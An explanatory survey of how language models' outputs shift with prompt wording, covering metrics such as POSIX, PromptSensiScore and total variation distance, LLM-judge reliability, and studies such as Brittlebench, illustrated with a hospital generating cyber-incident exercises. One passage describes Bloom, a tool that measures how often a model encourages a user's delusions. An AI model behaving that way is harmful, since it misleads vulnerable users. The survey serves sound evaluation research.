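One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If each entails the other, they have the same meaning, however different their words. Testers can have a trained classifier check for entailment and then put texts with the same meaning into one cluster. With *n* texts, where $|C_i|$ is the size of the cluster that contains text *i*, the inconsistency score is

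$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(n-|C_i|\right)}{n^2-n}$$

One measure of how much generated scenarios differ is the share of pairs that fall into different clusters. If ten scenarios form clusters of seven and three, 21 of the 45 possible pairs fall into different clusters, so the score is about 0.47.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried this method before settling on BERTScore. Almost every response formed its own cluster, because each had several sentences and nearly always contained some detail that the others lacked. They then relaxed the rule to require entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, but most pairs neither entailed nor contradicted each other. The scores were too high to distinguish between models or experiments. Whole scenarios are even longer and would almost certainly give the same result.

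The method is more promising for single statements. The hospital could extract the sentence on the reporting duty from each exercise and compare only those sentences. "Report within 72 hours" and "report within 24 hours" would fall into different clusters. However, it should only compare exercises to which the same duty applies.

### POSIX and PromptSensiScore

The prompt sensitivity index POSIX compares probabilities instead of texts. Suppose the model wrote exercise $y_j$ from wording $x_j$. The tester calculates how likely the model would have been to write exactly the same exercise from another wording, $x_i$, and repeats this for every pair of the *N* wordings:

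$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

$L_j$ is the number of tokens in exercise $y_j$, and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the briefs in the test. A value of 0.2 means that the probability changes by a factor of about 1.22 per token. The index can detect sensitivity even when two wordings produce the same text, because the model may have been much less likely to write it from one wording than from the other.

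Chatterjee and colleagues calculated POSIX for eight small open models. On multiple-choice questions, changes to the prompt template gave higher values than typos or paraphrases for all eight. On open-ended requests, which are closer to a scenario brief, paraphrases gave the highest values for six of the eight. A test that varies only the layout could therefore miss the changes that affect a generator most.

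POSIX has two serious drawbacks for the hospital. It requires the model's probability for a text the tester supplies, which many hosted services don't provide. It also averages over every token, so one important choice can have almost no effect on the score. Suppose the attack starts with phishing with probability 0.7 under wording A and 0.4 under wording B, and the rest of a 1,000-token exercise is equally likely under both. For an exercise that starts with phishing, the two log probabilities differ by ln 0.7 − ln 0.4 = 0.56. Divided by 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.001, although the hospital would get far fewer phishing exercises from wording B.

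Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare quality instead. Each output receives a score *Y* between 0 and 1. For a set *P* of wordings of one brief, they average the absolute differences between all pairs of scores:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)\right|}{\binom{|P|}{2}}$$

PromptSensiScore is the average of *S* over all briefs. If three wordings of one brief produce exercises with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the pairwise differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and *S* is their average, 0.2. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat values below 0.1 as high robustness, though they note that some tasks need a stricter standard.

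Two completely different exercises of equal quality add nothing to this score. That suits a hospital that wants variety, but testers who use it will also miss a wording that makes every attack start with phishing. If testers run each wording only once, the generator can also fail by chance. Suppose the wording has no effect, but scores for the same wording are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected difference between two scores is then about 0.11, which is above the 0.1 limit.

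### Sensitivity, consistency and attribute distributions

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, developed two measures for models that sort texts into *C* categories. They gave each model 30 rephrasings of an instruction and calculated $\bar p(c)$, the average probability of category *c* across the rephrasings. Their sensitivity measure is the normalised entropy of this distribution:

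$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p(c)\ln \bar p(c)$$

Sensitivity is 0 if the model always chooses the same category across rephrasings of a prompt and 1 if it uses all categories equally. Measuring it requires no answer key and can reveal an unclear instruction. When Llama 3 sorted questions by topic, questions about dates were among the most sensitive. After a sentence was added stating that dates belong in the "Number" category, the model correctly classified a question about when the Hindenburg crashed in 29 of 30 rephrasings, up from 17.

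To use this measure on scenarios, testers first sort them by a free attribute. Suppose the hospital generates 100 exercises from each wording and sorts them by whether the attackers get in through phishing. They do in 70 of the exercises from wording A and 40 of those from wording B. Phishing therefore accounts for 55% of the combined set, which gives a sensitivity of 0.993. But the sensitivity would be the same if each wording produced 55% phishing, even though the wording would then make no difference. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero, so that nearly all the variation came from the rephrasings. To isolate the effect of wording, the hospital would have to subtract the average of the two wordings' entropies, which leaves 0.993 − 0.926 = 0.067.

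Their second measure, consistency, compares the model's answers to two inputs that belong in the same category. It is 1 minus the total variation distance, which the hospital can use directly to compare its two wordings:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p_A,p_B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|p_A(c)-p_B(c)\right| = \frac{|0.7-0.4|+|0.3-0.6|}{2} = 0.30$$

This means that 30 of every 100 exercises from wording A would need a different way in to match the mix from wording B.

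This shift could barely change the average text similarity. Suppose two exercises have a similarity of 0.60 if the attackers get in by the same method and 0.58 if they don't, because most of the text describes the hospital and its staff in either case. The average similarity between exercises is then 0.592 within set A and 0.590 within set B. If wording B had produced 30 phishing exercises instead of 40, the two averages would be identical, even though phishing would have gone from the more common attack to the less common one.

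A distance of 0.30 needs to be compared with the distance that chance alone would produce. The hospital can get this baseline by generating a second batch of 100 exercises from wording A and comparing it with the first. If the second batch has 66 phishing exercises, the distance is 0.04. If the true rate of phishing exercises is 70%, two such batches will differ by about 0.05 on average and by more than 0.13 about one time in twenty, so 0.30 is strong evidence that the wording matters. With ten exercises per batch, the average distance between batches from the same wording would be about 0.16, and getting seven phishing exercises from one wording and four from the other could easily be due to chance.

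The number of categories also affects the baseline. If an attribute has 20 equally common categories, two batches of 100 scenarios generated from the same prompt wording would differ by about 0.25 on average. A fixed limit such as "no more than 0.2" therefore cannot be interpreted without a baseline for the same attribute and batch size.

A shuffling test gives a baseline without generating more exercises. The hospital randomly divides the 200 exercises into two groups of 100, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this thousands of times. In this example, fewer than one shuffle in twenty gives a distance above 0.14. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to whole texts. Its method samples many outputs, converts them into embeddings, and calculates how far a prompt change shifts their distribution and whether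 the shift is larger than chance would explain.

Attribute distances are the most direct way to measure the spread of free attributes, but they only cover attributes that testers thought to record. They can also miss how attributes combine. For example, two wordings might produce the same shares of phishing attacks and severe attacks, even though only one of them always makes the phishing attacks mild. For counts such as the number of disabled systems, total variation distance ignores how far apart the values are. It treats a shift from 20 systems to 21 the same as a shift from 20 to 200, so the hospital should also compare averages and spreads.

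### Rubric scores

Some qualities are hard to count, such as whether an exercise is realistic or at the right level for managers. Experts can rate these on a rubric, a scale that describes what each score requires. An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, can do the same for far more exercises. As with PromptSensiScore, two exercises with equal ratings can still differ.

Raters often disagree, and the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

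$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of exercises. They would agree on 90.5% even if each picked its failures at random, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found values of 0.3 to 0.6 among people rating generated text on subjective tasks, so human ratings need checking too.

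### Testing the judge

Testers need to know an LLM judge's measurement error before they trust its scores. The 2026 studies below tested judges on models' answers to questions and requests, so they don't show how well judges assess scenarios.

An LLM judge can give different results when it repeats the same comparison. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The result (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because nearly equal numbers of changes favoured each model. Close comparisons were the least stable, with the result changing on 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties but on only about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

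Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. The test was small and deliberately hard, with two judges from one company and answers of similar quality, so the 11-vote figure may not apply to other tests.

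Other results look more reassuring. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a judge scored the same outputs three times, and the average scores hardly changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judge's scoring ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the averages was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. These findings are consistent with Yorke's because errors on individual items can cancel out in an average. To compare the average realism of two wordings over many runs, the hospital could reasonably use one judgement per exercise. It should collect several judgements before rejecting a particular exercise.

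Different LLM judges disagree more than repeated runs of one judge. Yorke found kappas between 0.435 and 0.549 for pairs of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.763 for reruns of GPT-4.1. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models whether advice in areas such as finance was safe. The judges agreed in 74–79% of cases, depending on the language, but mostly because they gave the same common answer, so Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, was about zero.

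The judge's own prompt matters as well. Yorke compared the standard instructions with a version that put accuracy first, and the result changed on 26.9% of prompts. Unchanged reruns of the two versions differed on 21.2% and 19.3%, so the new instructions account for an excess of

$$26.9 - \frac{21.2+19.3}{2} \approx 6.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The hospital can use the same subtraction when it compares two wordings of its own brief. Without it, an unstable judge can make a generator look more sensitive than it is.

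Repeatability alone doesn't make a judge good. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning, and also removed some other instructions, its verdicts differed between reruns on only 5.6% of prompts. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge may have become more stable partly because it distinguished less between the answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which two small open models scored each response three times, therefore reports repeatability separately from agreement with human ratings.

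In a manual review of English and Hindi examples, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing, which is the most worrying finding for checklists. It sometimes failed to point out that a response had no warnings, even though its instructions asked about them. A judge with the same weakness might pass an exercise that never asks the managers about diverting patients. Across the six judges, agreement was generally higher on explicit features, such as a refusal or an explanation, than on broad questions about safety or cultural sensitivity. The hospital should therefore ask the judge to quote the sentence that contains the diversion decision, and fail the exercise if it can't.

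The hospital can measure the judge's errors by planting faults, as Härer did with the program that checks alerts. Its lawyers would confirm that a set of exercises is correct, and the testers would then put a wrong deadline into some copies and remove the diversion decision from others. Suppose the judge flags 80% of the faulty copies and 5% of the correct exercises. If it then flags 11% of a new batch, the estimated share of faulty exercises is

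$$\frac{0.11-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 8\%$$

With these error rates, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two wordings would appear as 7.5 points. The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both wordings. That could be false if, for example, wording B leads the generator to put the reporting duty in the middle of a long paragraph, where the judge more often misses a wrong deadline. The testers should therefore plant faults in exercises from both wordings and calculate the error rates separately for each.

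## Four views on when generated scenarios can be relied on

Suppose the hospital finds in its tests that 2% of the exercises from wording A misstate the reporting duty, compared with 10% from wording B. It could conclude that the generator is unreliable, that the scoring is too crude, that it should use many more prompts, or that none of this matters as long as somebody checks each exercise before the managers see it.

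All four conclusions have serious defenders. The arguments against the generator and the scoring come mostly from research on benchmark questions, so applying them to scenario generators is an extrapolation. People who build scenario generators for testing AI models argue for more prompts. Educators who use generated scenarios in training argue for checking each exercise.

### Distrust results from a single prompt

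In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested prompt changes that shouldn't matter. Writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage" above a text doesn't change the task, yet changes of this kind often moved the models' accuracy by several points, and sometimes by far more. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so researchers can't solve the problem by agreeing on one good layout. Sclar and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the spread between the scores under the best and worst layouts. They measured accuracy, but note that the same method works for other measures, such as text length or toxicity. The hospital could use the share of exercises that state the reporting duty correctly.

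In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) extend the argument from layout to paraphrase and conclude that "very little can be said" about a model from a single instruction. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were sensitive in much the same way as smaller open models, which challenges the common reply that the problem will disappear in larger models. Newer models have since replaced both, so someone would have to repeat the test to defend the same claim about current models.

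Shrivastava and colleagues come closest to studying scenario generation, but their models acted inside a scenario, advising a president during a military crisis, rather than writing one. They argue that different officers will phrase the same question differently, so a model sensitive to phrasing will give unpredictable advice. They also note that researchers use inconsistent answers to detect invented facts, on the theory that a model is less consistent when it is less confident. This second argument applies to the hospital's reporting duty, because if the deadline changes with the wording, the model probably isn't following the lawyers' sheet. It doesn't apply to how the attackers got in, since the brief allows many answers to that.

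Put bluntly, the position is that nobody should trust anything obtained from one prompt. Its defenders don't go that far. Sclar and colleagues accept that someone building a larger system can reasonably pick one layout that works well enough. Mizrahi and colleagues propose different scores for different users. If $\varepsilon(i)$ is the generator's performance with wording *i*, and *I* is the set of wordings tested, then

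$$\mathrm{MaxP} = \max_{i\in I}\varepsilon(i) \qquad \mathrm{AvgP} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\varepsilon(i) \qquad \mathrm{CPS} = \mathrm{MaxP}\,\big(1-(\mathrm{MaxP}-\mathrm{AvgP})\big)$$

MaxP is for developers who will put every request into one fixed template. AvgP describes how well a model handles paraphrases in general. CPS, the combined performance score, is for products in which users write their own prompts. It penalises a model whose best result is far above its average.

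Suppose generator X meets all three of the hospital's requirements in 98% of exercises with its best wording, but in only 70% on average across wordings. For generator Y, the figures are 92% and 88%. X has the higher MaxP, but its CPS is 0.71, compared with 0.88 for Y. The hospital should choose X if it can make every planner use the best template, and Y if planners will word their own prompts. Before settling on X, the hospital should test the template on fresh exercises, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, because the best of many wordings may have scored highest partly by luck.

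The case for distrust would no longer hold if planners who knew nothing about the test wrote new prompts and pass rates varied no more across those prompts than across repeated batches from a single prompt.

### Check the scoring first

Prompt phrasing has a surprisingly large reported effect on models, given that developers train them on instructions phrased in many different ways. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this effect comes from how researchers score the answers. Some tests search the output for an answer in an expected form, while others use only the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted options and ignore the text it writes. When a new prompt leads the model to express a correct answer differently, a rigid scoring rule marks it wrong, and measured accuracy falls. Hua and colleagues found far less variation on several benchmarks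 when an LLM judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

The hospital could easily make this mistake. Wording B never uses the word "timeline", so the generator might put a good timeline under the heading "How the night unfolds". A program that searches for "timeline" would fail that exercise and rate wording B as worse. But a wrong reporting deadline is an error however the exercise is scored.

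A rule-based program can replace an LLM judge in some cases. On a mathematics benchmark, scores from a program that recognised equivalent expressions also showed little sensitivity to wording. The practical advice is to score what the output means and compare the scores with human ratings before asking whether the wording matters.

Hua and colleagues tested questions with known answers. The hospital can check the reporting duty against a known answer, but not whether an attack suits its managers. Steady accuracy is also not evidence about free attributes, such as how often an attack starts with phishing.

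The hospital could test this explanation by having lawyers read the exercises without knowing which wording produced them. If they found the same gap between 2% and 10%, the scoring wouldn't be the cause. A smaller gap would support Hua and colleagues only if the new scoring method also caught planted errors, because a method that passes nearly everything would make any generator look consistent across wordings.

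### Vary the prompts and record them

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) want their generator to produce different scenarios. Bloom tests how often a language model shows a particular behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. The researcher writes a *seed*, a file with a description of the behaviour, optional example conversations, the choice of models and other settings. One model then studies the description and invents scenarios, another acts them out with the model under test, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

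A single scenario can't show how often a behaviour occurs. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, some scenarios nearly always drew out the behaviour and others almost never did. For the rest, a small change to the scenario could determine whether the behaviour appeared. A fixed list of scenarios also becomes less useful over time, because it may end up in the training data of later models. Bloom therefore writes new scenarios each time, even from the same seed, and its developers expect only the overall rate to stay similar. They tell users to always cite a result with its seed.

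This position is compatible with much of the case for distrust. Gupta and colleagues cite Sclar and colleagues when explaining why Bloom's results can't be compared directly with those of existing benchmarks. They expect a model's behaviour to depend on the situation, so they sample many situations and report the average.

Builders of training data also vary their prompts. Hua and colleagues point to FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions, two collections used to teach models to follow instructions, with tasks phrased in many ways. Both consist of language tasks, so they only indirectly support varying prompts for scenario generators.

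A hospital that took this approach would ask for specific differences, such as a stolen password in one exercise and a compromised supplier in the next. It would keep every prompt, model version and settings, and assess the exercises as a set. Just rewording the brief would be a less dependable way to get variety. Bloom has a separate diversity setting that varies the scenarios themselves. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each.

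Even a varied set of scenarios can be lopsided. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions for a test of political bias, the choice of model strongly affected the questions' political slant. Recording which model was used lets others notice such a slant but doesn't remove it.

Either of two findings would undermine the approach. One is that repeated sets from the same seed give very different overall results, which would make citing the seed of little use. The other is that the deliberate variation changes only names and dates while producing more errors in the fixed requirements.

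### Judge the scenario itself

Trainees see only the text of an exercise, which is fixed once an expert has approved it, so it makes no difference to them what the model would have written from another prompt. Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues (2025) say in *A guide to prompt design*, written for healthcare simulation, that human review "remains essential" however carefully the user designs the prompt.

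They still write that output quality depends heavily on the prompt, and warn that a vague request such as "make a diabetes case" can produce irrelevant illnesses that distract learners. They also call for research on how different prompting strategies affect the material. Barra and colleagues take a similar position, having refined their prompts systematically but left final approval to the educator.

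*Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* (Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this approach differs from prompt testing. GPT-5 wrote a case about a heart patient, and a professor of cardiology and a professor of emergency medicine reviewed it in two rounds. The team made every correction by prompting the model again, not by editing the text. They didn't keep the full conversation, so nobody can repeat the process prompt by prompt. That would be a serious gap for someone testing the generator, but the team published the whole case, so another medical school can review and use it without knowing how the prompts were worded.

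Other educators use more formal checks. *Development and content validity of an AI-assisted simulation scenario for orthotic fabrication* used expert reviewers to assess a scenario about making a hand splint. Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?*, scored generated scenarios with an existing tool.

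At the hospital, a clinician, a security specialist and a lawyer would read each exercise, and the organisers would later check whether the managers made better decisions. This is practical for a few exercises a year, but much harder for a developer who generates thousands of scenarios, and impossible for injects that a generator writes and delivers during the exercise. Reviewers who see one exercise at a time may also not notice that the set lacks variety.

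The educators' argument depends on reviewers catching the problems that matter. It would fail if reviewers regularly approved exercises that misstated a reporting duty, or if managers learned less from approved exercises generated from certain prompt wordings.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is whether prompt sensitivity is real. Sclar and colleagues attribute it to the models, while Hua and colleagues attribute much of it to the scoring. Both could be partly right, since a crude scoring rule can exaggerate a difference that would still exist under a better one. Testers can check this by scoring the same outputs with both rules.

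Even if the effect is real on benchmarks, its size may differ in free-form output. A scenario leaves the model far more choices than a multiple-choice question does, so both wording and chance can affect the output more. Shrivastava and colleagues state in their abstract that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. In their detailed results, however, rewordings that fully kept the meaning caused no more inconsistency than sampling at a temperature of 0.2. The effects were larger when they also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, but for a scenario generator those changes would amount to a new brief.

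People also disagree about how much of the effect reaches the trainee. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the exercises that misstate the reporting duty and approve all the others. With the error rates of 2% and 10% from the start of this section, about 0.4% of the approved exercises from wording A would be wrong, and about 2.2% of those from wording B. Review would prevent most of the harm, but a manager would still be about five times as likely to get a faulty exercise if the planner used wording B. If nobody reviews the scenarios, as may happen when a developer generates them in bulk for an AI system, the error rates stay at 2% and 10%.

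The last disagreement is over whether a finite test can cover untried prompts. Sclar and colleagues call a full search of possible layouts intractable because each added layout requires more computation. They estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen the spread in accuracy by at least five percentage points on about 17% of tasks. They also could not predict a layout's accuracy from that of similar layouts. In sequences of three layouts, each one small change away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily only about a third of the time, as random ordering would produce.

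A random sample of planners' prompts can show how often similar prompts fail, but it can't guarantee that none will. The hospital can avoid much of the problem by locking the template, although new details in the slots still create new prompts. Gupta and colleagues instead limit the claim by tying each result to a recorded seed. Educators inspect the finished exercise, so they need a guarantee about other prompts only if the generator will write for trainees without review.

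## Whether sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They took 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks and varied details such as capitalization, separators and the numbering of the options. For each task, they drew ten layouts at random and compared the best result with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest came from the open model LLaMA-2-13B. When they tested 320 layouts on GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

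Such gaps can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different layout. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues also found large differences between paraphrased instructions.

The size of a gap also depends on how researchers decide whether an answer is correct. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues treated the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. The gaps were even larger when they instead checked whether the output began with the expected answer.

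Suppose researchers score a model's answer by ranking the probabilities of A, B, C and D as its first word, but the model is about to write "The answer is B". Nearly all the probability goes to "The", and B may not rank first among the letters. Another prompt layout might lead the model to start with the letter. The model would choose B either way, but its measured accuracy could change.

### Letting a judge read the answers

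Hua and colleagues measured how much of the effect comes from scoring rules like these. They tested four small open models and three models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. Where a conventional scoring rule was available, they compared it with an LLM judge.

The largest change came on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under probability ranking, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also compared the rankings of the four open models across templates. The average rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same under every template, rose from 0.30 under probability ranking to 0.92 with the judge.

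On other benchmarks the judge helped less. For the same four models, the rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Two templates could therefore still rank the models quite differently on GPQA. Small changes in accuracy can be enough to cause this when models have similar scores.

When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the results on ARC-Challenge were nearly the same for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, whose standard deviation across templates was 2 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged them. A judge can therefore create apparent sensitivity too, although the effect here was small.

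Scoring produced most of Gemma-2's 28-point deviation, since Hua and colleagues changed the scoring and kept the model and templates the same. The evidence is less direct for the 76-point gap, which was measured on an older model and different tasks. A judge would have to score LLaMA-2-13B's written answers on those tasks to show how much of the gap would remain under that scoring.

### Steady averages and unstable answers

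For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had annotators hand-mark one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions overall, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On the rest, whether it was right depended on the template. The share of consistent results was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA.

An average can stay almost constant while this happens. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model's answers to 140 of them are unstable, the same share as on ARC-Challenge. If each template gets each unstable question right half the time, independently, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of

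$$\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 5.9$$

Accuracy then varies by about 0.6 percentage points, close to Gemma-2's half point with the judge. We should therefore expect a very small standard deviation if one question in seven is unstable and the changes mostly cancel out.

Hua and colleagues conclude from the human marks that templates have little effect on correctness. That is a reasonable conclusion for comparing models on a large benchmark, but a hospital that runs one exercise a year depends on a single output. If that output states the hospital's reporting duty correctly under wording A and incorrectly under wording B, a stable average over a thousand other briefs does not help the hospital.

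Some of this instability may be chance rather than a lasting effect of wording, because all the models used greedy decoding, which can exaggerate small differences between prompts.

### Adding typos, padding and paraphrases

In the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on newer models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy on the original and altered questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

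| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
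| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The drop of about 21% that Romanou and colleagues report in their abstract is the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B. Putting quotation marks around the question cut the model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, or to 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Random guessing would score 20–25% on questions with four or five options, so wrong choices alone are unlikely to explain a score of 10.7%. The scoring program accepts only a letter inside a particular tag, and the model probably often failed to write one. If so, Hua and colleagues' objection also applies to part of the largest drop in *Brittlebench*.

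Such a failure can still matter in practice. Romanou and colleagues also had models write short programs from prompts in which some words had stray spaces in the middle, and the models copied the broken words into their code. Under word-level noise, the share of Qwen 3 32B's programs that passed their tests fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. Programs failed even when their logic was sound. A stray space that stops a driving-simulator script from running makes the script useless, but a manager in a tabletop exercise would read past it.

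A single kind of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Layout disturbed the rankings much more than rephrasing did, with an average correlation of 0.63 for line breaks around the question and between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases.

### How far the two sets of results agree

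On paraphrases, the results mostly agree. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points to the worst kind of paraphrase, no open model lost more than 1.18, and the two Llama 3.1 models gained about 2 to 3 points from most paraphrases. GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.66 points, but it lost at least 3.5 under every change except padding. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude. The new phrasing may therefore explain only a small part of GPT-5's loss on paraphrases. The 95% confidence interval for that loss is also wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the effect varied greatly between benchmarks.

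Word-level noise, which Hua and colleagues did not test, lowered Claude's score by 6.49 points and GPT-5's by 9.32. A better judge can't recover those points if the model really chose the wrong option. But the default typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, so the prompts had far more errors than a planner at the hospital would normally make. These losses are also from the worst of six kinds of noise, and the average loss across all six was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5.

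The two studies' results are closer when individual answers are compared. Romanou and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in correctness came from different versions of the same question. The share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. A model that is right 80% of the time would have a share of one half if 32% of the questions were coin tosses and its answers to the rest never changed.

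For the human marks on each benchmark, Hua and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that here measures agreement among the 12 templates. With right-or-wrong marks, we can convert it into the same kind of share:

$$\text{share within questions} = \frac{11}{12}\,(1-\kappa)$$

Their values run from 0.67 to 0.79, which gives shares of 19% to 30%. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but these shares are not far below those for Claude and GPT-5. Scoring can explain much of the largest swings in accuracy. But even when people mark the answers and the prompts contain no deliberate errors, about a fifth to a third of the variation in correctness is between versions of the same question.

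### What may happen inside the model

Two recent papers try to explain why a model reacts to changes that leave the meaning alone. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at each layer of a model. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states. Let $\Delta h$ be the difference between them, and let $g$ be the gradient, which describes how quickly the log probability of a particular next token changes as the hidden state changes. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line over a short distance, gives

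$$\Delta \log p \approx g^{\top}\Delta h \qquad\text{and so}\qquad |\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

The second expression is an approximate upper limit on how much the rewording can change the token's log probability. If the gradient has length 0.01 and the states are 70 apart, the limit is 0.7, so the rewording could at most about double or halve the token's probability.

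Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and its representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together over most of its layers. In language models, the representations of equivalent prompts moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank in later layers, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose. Typos separated the states more than paraphrases did, probably because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. This fits the larger losses from word-level noise in *Brittlebench*.

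The explanation is incomplete because a high limit allows a large change in probability without guaranteeing one, and a straight-line approximation may be poor over a distance of 70. Liu and Chu also forced the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer, which reduced sensitivity. That supports the idea that the distance causes sensitivity, although we would expect some reduction anyway because the later layers then start from the same numbers. They studied models with no more than 4 billion parameters and looked at the probability of one token at a time, whereas a scenario contains thousands of tokens.

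Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look instead at how words combine to produce an answer. They mask words in the input and record how the score of the correct answer changes. If $v(S)$ is the score when the model sees only the words in *S*, the interaction between two words *a* and *b* is

$$I_{\{a,b\}} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

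The interaction between two words is what the pair contributes beyond what each word contributes separately. "Green hand", for example, means a beginner, which neither word means alone. The same method extends to larger groups of words, and the interactions of all the groups add up to the model's score.

One of their examples asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model still connected laying with eggs, but the combination of words needed to answer the question had lost its effect.

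Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions in the cases Qin and colleagues examined still reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Some of these changes must have cancelled out, or the remaining score was still high enough for the same answer to win. A test that records only final answers misses these changes. If the hospital gets the correct reporting duty from five wordings, it can't tell from those outputs alone whether the model would get a sixth right comfortably or only narrowly.

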